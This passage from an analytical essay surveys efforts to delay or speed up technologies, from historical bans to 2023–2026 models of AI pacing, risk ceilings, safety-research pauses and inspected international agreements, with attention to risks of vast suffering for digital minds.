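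Regular checks help most when a funder can easily change course. A government can stop funding a vaccine project after three years if the project starts to look dangerous, but it can't undo the publication of instructions for making a pathogen.

Nielsen also wonders about prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. These could help with near-term questions, such as when benchtop DNA machines will be able to make a whole virus. They are much less suited to the questions that matter most here, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out, and few people would tie up their money for a century to bet on the welfare of digital minds.

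#### What a funder can leave to the market

A funder doesn't have to sort technologies whose makers already have good reasons to make them safe. The first commercial jet, the de Havilland Comet, had three crashes in its first year and never really recovered. Other manufacturers learned quickly, and airliners became extremely safe. Nielsen calls this a safety loop. It works when customers bear an obvious and immediate risk, but works badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure, or borne by someone else.

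By this standard, astronomical suffering is about the worst case imaginable for the market. The victims wouldn't be customers, so a company would lose no sales by mistreating them. Most of them don't exist yet, and nobody knows how to measure what they would feel. So even a badly informed funder may have more to contribute here than in aircraft safety, provided it avoids making things worse.

### Have people delayed or reordered technologies before?

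In China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to make wars of conquest impractical by teaching cities how to withstand a siege. Sieges continued, but Sandberg suggests that their effort may be the earliest case of speeding up one technology to reduce the harm from another.

For slowing technologies down, Sandberg has collected a range of modern cases. The table shows six of them.

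| Technology | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Margarine | Canada prohibited it from 1886 to 1949, largely because of the dairy industry | A long delay in one country |
| Strong encryption | The United States tried to limit its spread in the 1990s | Mostly failed, because code crosses borders easily |
| Embryonic stem cell research | The United States restricted federal funding in 1996, then allowed work on 61 existing cell lines in 2001 | Private donors and state governments paid for it instead |
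| Weather control as a weapon | An international convention prohibited it in 1977 | No useful weapon exists, but early attempts had worked poorly anyway |
| Blinding laser weapons | Countries agreed a ban in 1995, in force from 1998 | Little interest in them since, though armies have developed lasers that dazzle |
| Human cloning | Most countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep | Apparently successful, because few people wanted it |

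None of the technology bans Sandberg studied was completely effective. He concludes that bans can still work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand.

The successes are weaker evidence than they look. If almost nobody wanted to clone people, human cloning might not have happened even without a ban. To show that a ban delayed a technology, we would have to know when it would otherwise have arrived, and nobody does. Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that restrictions can hold back a technology governments badly want, since only nine countries have them more than seventy years after the first bomb. But the materials are so hard to produce that inspectors have something to look for, and Sandberg thinks political pressure has mattered more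 than law.

Research may be easier to slow than a finished product. Scientists usually work in the open and need money and a good reputation, and businesses avoid legal uncertainty. When the United States has placed inventions under secrecy orders, other inventors have built on them less, even after the government lifted the orders. One invention it kept secret was a method of enriching uranium with lasers, the kind of research Bostrom advised against.

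Some of the technologies that suffering reducers most want to delay fit these conditions better than others. Settling other stars would take enormous, visible projects, and few people are in a hurry to start, so it is a good candidate for an agreed delay. Brain emulation would need elaborate scanning equipment at first, but anyone with a copy of an emulation and enough computing power could run it, so the time to restrict the technology is before the first emulation exists. Conscious software fits worst, because it would be easy to copy and very hard to detect.

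Efforts to speed up technologies have a better record, at least where governments have spent heavily. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought its technology forward by a decade or more. Both are poor models for a research funder, because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in a race with an enemy.

Solar power is a better model. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped has doubled. After three doublings a panel costs about half as much as it did (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51), and after ten about a tenth. A government that pays for early panels, when hardly anyone else will buy them, makes later ones cheaper for everybody. Solar panels came long after coal, so the protection arrived after the danger, but a late substitute can still prevent a great deal of harm.

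AI safeguards might not get cheaper the way solar panels did. People buy solar panels because they want electricity, so the market grows as the price falls. Demand for a safeguard against a rare kind of suffering could stay close to zero even if the safeguard were nearly free.

The clearest attempt to put a defence first is in cryptography. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use when Sandberg wrote. Cryptographers foresaw this and began developing systems that it can't break. The danger follows directly from what the machine does, experts agree on what a good defence is, and the defence doesn't help attackers. Even so, the defence has to arrive well before the danger. If a message must stay secret for twenty years and the computer arrives in fifteen, an eavesdropper who records the message today can read it five years too soon.

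## Defensive technology programmes and models of pacing, 2023 to 2026

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the protective half of Bostrom's strategy a new name, defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He was answering "effective accelerationism", whose supporters want all technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shared much of their enthusiasm but wanted people to start with technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. Such technologies make physical infrastructure more resilient, or protect people from disease, computers from hackers, or public debate from deception.

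The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin counts concentrated power among the dangers, so he would reject a defence that works only if one government watches everybody, even if it stopped every pandemic. Bostrom instead asks whether a technology lowers existential risk, whoever controls it, and his general solution to a vulnerable world was very effective policing and strong global governance.

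Defensive technology could lower some risks of vast suffering and raise others. A cruel ruler would find it harder to take over a world where power is widely spread. But tools that keep outsiders away from private computers would also protect someone who used one to torment digital minds. Neighbours could do little to stop the sadistic planet owners in Sotala and Gloor's example.

In a later review, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin moved some way towards the delaying half of the strategy, because superintelligence might arrive before the defences. He proposed first making people who build, deploy or use AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Although d/acc is a decentralised movement, this control would be fairly centralised, since large AI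 chips would stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week.

Some money has gone into defences of this kind. Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start companies, has run a programme for founders called def/acc. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which aims at AI systems that engineers can mathematically check for safety. Clancy (2024) estimates in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the world spends about $357 billion a year on basic science, nearly five thousand times ARIA's commitment. So it matters a great deal whether science also favours defenders when no one steers it.

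### Does faster science favour defenders?

Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether a funder should speed up science if science will also let terrorists engineer viruses. He took his estimates of the danger from a 2022 forecasting tournament. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions, and the rest were experts on the subject.

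Forecasts by experts and superforecasters both imply that engineered pandemics will become more likely from the late 2030s. Leaving extinction aside, the extra deaths are too few to outweigh the benefits of science. In Clancy's model, faster science would do more harm than good only if the new danger killed more than roughly 0.15 percent of people a year. The experts' forecasts imply about 0.04 percent and the superforecasters' about 0.002 percent.

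Including the risk of extinction changes the answer. The experts' forecasts imply a risk of 0.023 percent a year, about 140 times the superforecasters' figure. If the experts are right, faster science is a mistake for anyone who thinks the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of humanity's present welfare. That threshold rises to at least 20,000 years if the superforecasters are right. Clancy counts extinction as the loss of a good future, so someone who doubts that the future will be good has much less reason to slow science down to avoid extinction.

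#### The ratio of defence to offence

In an appendix, Clancy gives a reason to think faster science makes people safer. New inventions are expensive at first, so large organisations get them before small groups do. Most people don't want to commit mass murder, so the groups that do will tend to be small.

Suppose that scientific discoveries increase the number of things technology can do by a fraction *g* every year. Large organisations can do all of them, which we can call *A*. Small groups get each new capability *T* years later, so they have only what large organisations had *T* years ago, or *A* / (1 + *g*)^*T*. A share *s* of capabilities is useful for defence and a share *o* for offence. If large organisations only defend and small groups only attack, defenders have *sA* capabilities and attackers have *oA* / (1 + *g*)^*T*. Dividing the first by the second gives:

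defence / offence = (*s* / *o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

The ratio rises with *g*, because faster science lets defenders get further ahead during the *T* years. With equal shares and a lag of 20 years, defenders have 1.81 times as many capabilities at 3 percent growth and 2.19 times as many at 4 percent.

This holds even if science produces far more weapons than defences, but then it isn't very comforting. If weapons are ten times as common, the same acceleration raises the ratio only from 0.18 to 0.22. The number of weapons available to small groups also keeps growing, doubling every 23 years at 3 percent growth, and one that nobody can stop might be enough.

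The lag has to stay the same, too. If science speeds up from 3 to 4 percent but the lag falls below about 15 years, attackers gain on defenders. AI could shorten it by giving small groups skills that only large teams used to have. Clancy considers a case where AI gives small groups a fraction *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio then becomes:

defence / offence = *s* / (*o* × [*x* + (1 − *x*) / (1 + *g*)^*T*])

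(Clancy's appendix has a 1 in place of the lone *x*, apparently by mistake.) If *x* is one half and the shares are equal, the ratio at 3 percent growth falls from 1.81 to 1.29, and no acceleration can raise it above 2. If small groups get everything at once, faster science doesn't help.

The acceleration also has to last, because after a single burst of discovery, small groups catch up *T* years later and the ratio returns to its old value.

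The most important assumption is that large organisations don't attack. When two states threaten each other, both have the latest weapons and the lag protects neither. This is a serious problem for applying the result to astronomical suffering, because the likely culprits are companies, governments and powerful AIs. They would get each new capability first, and the minds they mistreated would have no laboratories in which to develop defences.

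#### Getting through the danger quickly

Clancy also thinks scientists would respond quickly to a new danger. In 2020 roughly one new paper in every 20 to 25 was related to Covid-19, and the United States greatly increased its funding for infectious disease research after AIDS appeared. The experts' forecasts fit this view, since they imply that the annual chance of a major engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 percent afterwards. Faster science shortens the period of vulnerability if it brings the end of the danger forward by more than the start.

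The numbers are less favourable if only an outside event, such as transformative AI, can end the danger. A programme that brings the danger a year closer must then cut the annual extinction risk by about 2 percent to break even. By comparison, Clancy estimates that a year of science normally cuts ordinary mortality risks by about 0.26 percent.

He puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6 percent, and recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals. That separation is reasonable for pandemics, where governments already want both, but it would leave digital minds with very little protection, because scientists responded to AIDS and Covid-19 after people had fallen ill and voters had noticed.

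### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Slowing a technology down can be useful even if nobody builds a defence, because people may learn how dangerous the technology is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. The firm can learn by scaling up and seeing what happens, or by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear, but it can't undo what it has already scaled up.

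Suppose a technology has a 60 percent chance of being safe, and would bring society a benefit of 10 if safe and a loss of 15 if dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15, or zero. If waiting a year shows whether it is safe but reduces the benefit by a tenth, society can release it only if it is safe, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 9, or 5.4. A firm that would keep all the gains but bear only 1 of the 15 in losses expects 5.6 from releasing it now and 5.4 from waiting, so it won't wait unless it is forced to.

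A regulator could tax the firm, ban the technology or cap it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society's guaranteed payoff is highest when the regulator caps how far the firm may have scaled up by each date and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Their result assumes that the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how greedy it is.

The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it were scaling the technology itself, using only what it knows. The firm always cares relatively more about the gains than society does, so if the firm wants to go slower than the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only rule that offers the same guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

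An extension of the model includes work on defences. In it, a bad technology can become a good one while people wait, for instance because researchers find a vaccine or a way to make an AI safe. This becomes less likely the further the firm has already scaled up. Waiting therefore gives people time to develop protection as well as to learn more about the technology.

Two assumptions matter for suffering. The first is that a loss is whatever society counts as one, so if voters don't care about digital minds, the regulator has no reason to slow down a profitable technology that torments those minds. The second is that waiting teaches people something. People may learn about a drug's side effects just by waiting, but they won't learn whether a program feels pain unless someone works on the question.

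### The calls to pace AI in 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published four options for slowing the leading American AI companies. A company could pause its work on stronger models and use all its computing power to serve customers. It could reserve at least 70 percent of its computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It could do its research with models nine months out of date. Or it could keep existential risk, as judged by outside assessors, below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

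Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing. He also proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. These evaluators would slow progress only if a company or government acted on the dangers they reported.

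Bostrom's latest view is more favourable to haste. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since without superintelligence everyone now living will probably die of old age or another cause. Under many of his assumptions, people should move quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

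This is closer to his view in 2002 than in 2014, but he now leaves out future generations, whose interests had been his main reason for putting safety before speed. He also leaves out nearly all the possible victims of astronomical suffering, who don't exist yet.

### Risk ceilings and deadlines

A government that limits AI wants to keep the danger low without delaying its own companies so long that a rival country overtakes them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when a government can do both. Gan found that the answer depends on how productive safety research is. Uncertainty about that productivity had left the Open Philanthropy researcher undecided a decade earlier.

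Gan's model covers the period from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as people permanently losing control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan warns that his results are consequences of these assumptions rather than predictions. In surveys of AI researchers, the median risk estimate is much lower, at 5 to 10 percent.

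At any moment, the danger per month is:

danger = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state risk of using a model at the current level of capability, *k* is the step risk of making it more capable, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* can change as capability increases. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the danger from the present model and all later ones.

Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together and allows a delay of 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If the whole company worked on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17.2 months. They have 30, which is 18 plus the permitted 12. But if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive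 as Gan assumes, they would need more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay.

He is quite optimistic about how productive safety research would be. He assumes that at a company's usual level of effort, researchers would halve the danger in about eight months, whereas in the Open Philanthropy researcher's examples, research took 10 or 20 years to halve the risk from AI. AI systems may speed up safety research enormously, but nobody has measured how much a month of this research reduces the danger.

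#### Learn first, then catch up

Gan's own proposal is to do safety research first. For a year, the company stops improving its models and puts all its compute into safety. Its compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much. It can then follow its original path, reaching every milestone exactly a year late. This takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

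This keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with seven and a half months of pure safety research would also leave an 8 percent risk, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent of that value.

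In Gan's main case, a one-year pause for safety research works best at the beginning, when waiting is safest and the most danger lies ahead. A later pause is sometimes better, as Bostrom suggested, because researchers can learn more from stronger models. If the productivity of safety research triples over time and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start is just after the ninth month. Even then, starting later lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

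#### When slowing down makes things worse

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk, because the company still takes every dangerous step and spends longer with dangerous models in use. In that case, reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, at levels that cause a year's delay, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 points, because this slows progress mostly near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

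A one-year pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learned anything. Compute builds up during the pause, so the company then gets through the most dangerous months faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk instead. This result is fragile because Gan assumes that a capability gain is equally dangerous however fast it happens. If faster gains are more dangerous, the early pause could also raise the risk.

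Gan's model includes no danger after the strongest AI exists under human control. The risk of astronomical suffering may begin at that point, since the people in control could be cruel or indifferent to digital minds. Gan also treats every AI model that serves customers as a pure benefit. If these AI models could suffer, a pause that sent all compute to customers would look much worse, because it would raise the customers' share from 45 to 100 percent and more than double the number of AI models at work.

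### When a rival keeps going

In that model, Gan represents the rival country only by the deadline. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a follower that starts six months behind the leader and never slows down. The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying gets harder as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops completely.

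A rule that makes the leader's programme safer can make the world more dangerous. If we ignore the follower, the monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But it raises the chance that either country causes one from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader in the last and most dangerous stage. This lets the follower draw almost level, leaving two very dangerous programmes instead of one.

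| Policy in the leading country | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both programmes run to the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| One-year pause for safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for stronger models, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Researchers use older models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The middle column assumes that the first country to build the most advanced AI can make the other country's programme safe too. If it can't, the ceiling is no worse than full speed, but no policy on the list gets the risk below 86 percent. The case against the ceiling therefore depends on that assumption. The case for involving both countries is much stronger, because in the right-hand column the leader can do little by itself.

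#### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Both countries could agree to stop making their models more capable and continue only with safety research, but each would still be tempted to cheat. Gan gives both countries the same invented payoffs: 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 for a country that secretly advances alone, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up with 1.0.

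Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting away with it is at most (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 68 percent. The inspectors therefore have to catch only about 32 percent of attempts in time. That may deter a government that calculates like this one, but it offers little protection if a single successful attempt could be disastrous.

The time available for catching a cheat shrinks during the pause. Compute keeps growing, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. Catching up takes 12 months if the cheating begins when the pause does, 8.6 months if it begins a year later and 5.7 months if it begins two years later. Inspections therefore have to become more frequent, and eventually they cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months of pausing,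 when a cheater would need less than 6.9 months to catch up.

Halving the cost of inspections would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also agreed to do the same amount of safety research, the agreement would last 25.5 months, because cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more. The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause of five years. But Gan's figures come from invented payoffs, and inspections might become cheaper over time.

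### If catastrophe means suffering instead of extinction

Gan's agreement model gives a catastrophe a value of zero for each country, before subtracting the country's costs, because nobody survives to enjoy anything. This is natural for extinction, but vast suffering would be worse than nothing, so its value should be negative, which changes what governments would do.

Gan assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. A country values its own survival at 1, full control of the future at 4 and catastrophe at zero. If the average catastrophe is instead worth −*V*, each payoff falls by *V* times the chance of catastrophe.

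| Value of a catastrophe | Both pause | Advance alone | Both advance | Wait while the other advances |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| −4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| −10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −3.0 | −1.4 |

In the first row, inspections work because a country that catches the other cheating would rather race (1.0) than wait (0.6). In the second row, a country still does better by cheating (2.4) than by complying (2.1). But the country that catches the cheater would now rather wait (−0.2) than race (−0.6), because a race would double the chance of something terrible. The cheater knows this, so the threat to restart is empty and better inspections would not deter cheating. The countries would need a punishment less dangerous than a race, such as a trade embargo.

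In the last row, catastrophe is so bad that each country prefers to pause whatever the other does, and they don't need an agreement. The threat to restart fails once *V* is more than 2, and the temptation to cheat disappears once *V* is more than 7. If only one catastrophe in ten leads to vast suffering, that suffering has to be worth −20 for *V* to average 2, and −70 for it to average 7.

So as concern about suffering increases, cooperation first becomes harder and then becomes easy. Gan found something similar when he replaced his mild risks with the much higher ones from his main scenario. A race was so dangerous that the leader wouldn't respond if a rival cheated, and an agreement became possible only after six months of safety research made a race easier to survive.

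The table assumes that both governments care equally about a catastrophe. If one values a catastrophe at −10 and the other at zero, the first will pause whatever the other does. The second gets 3.2 by advancing and only 2.5 by pausing, so it advances and wins control of the future. This is Tomasik's selective reflectiveness between countries. Persuading just one government to take astronomical suffering seriously could therefore give the other control of the future.
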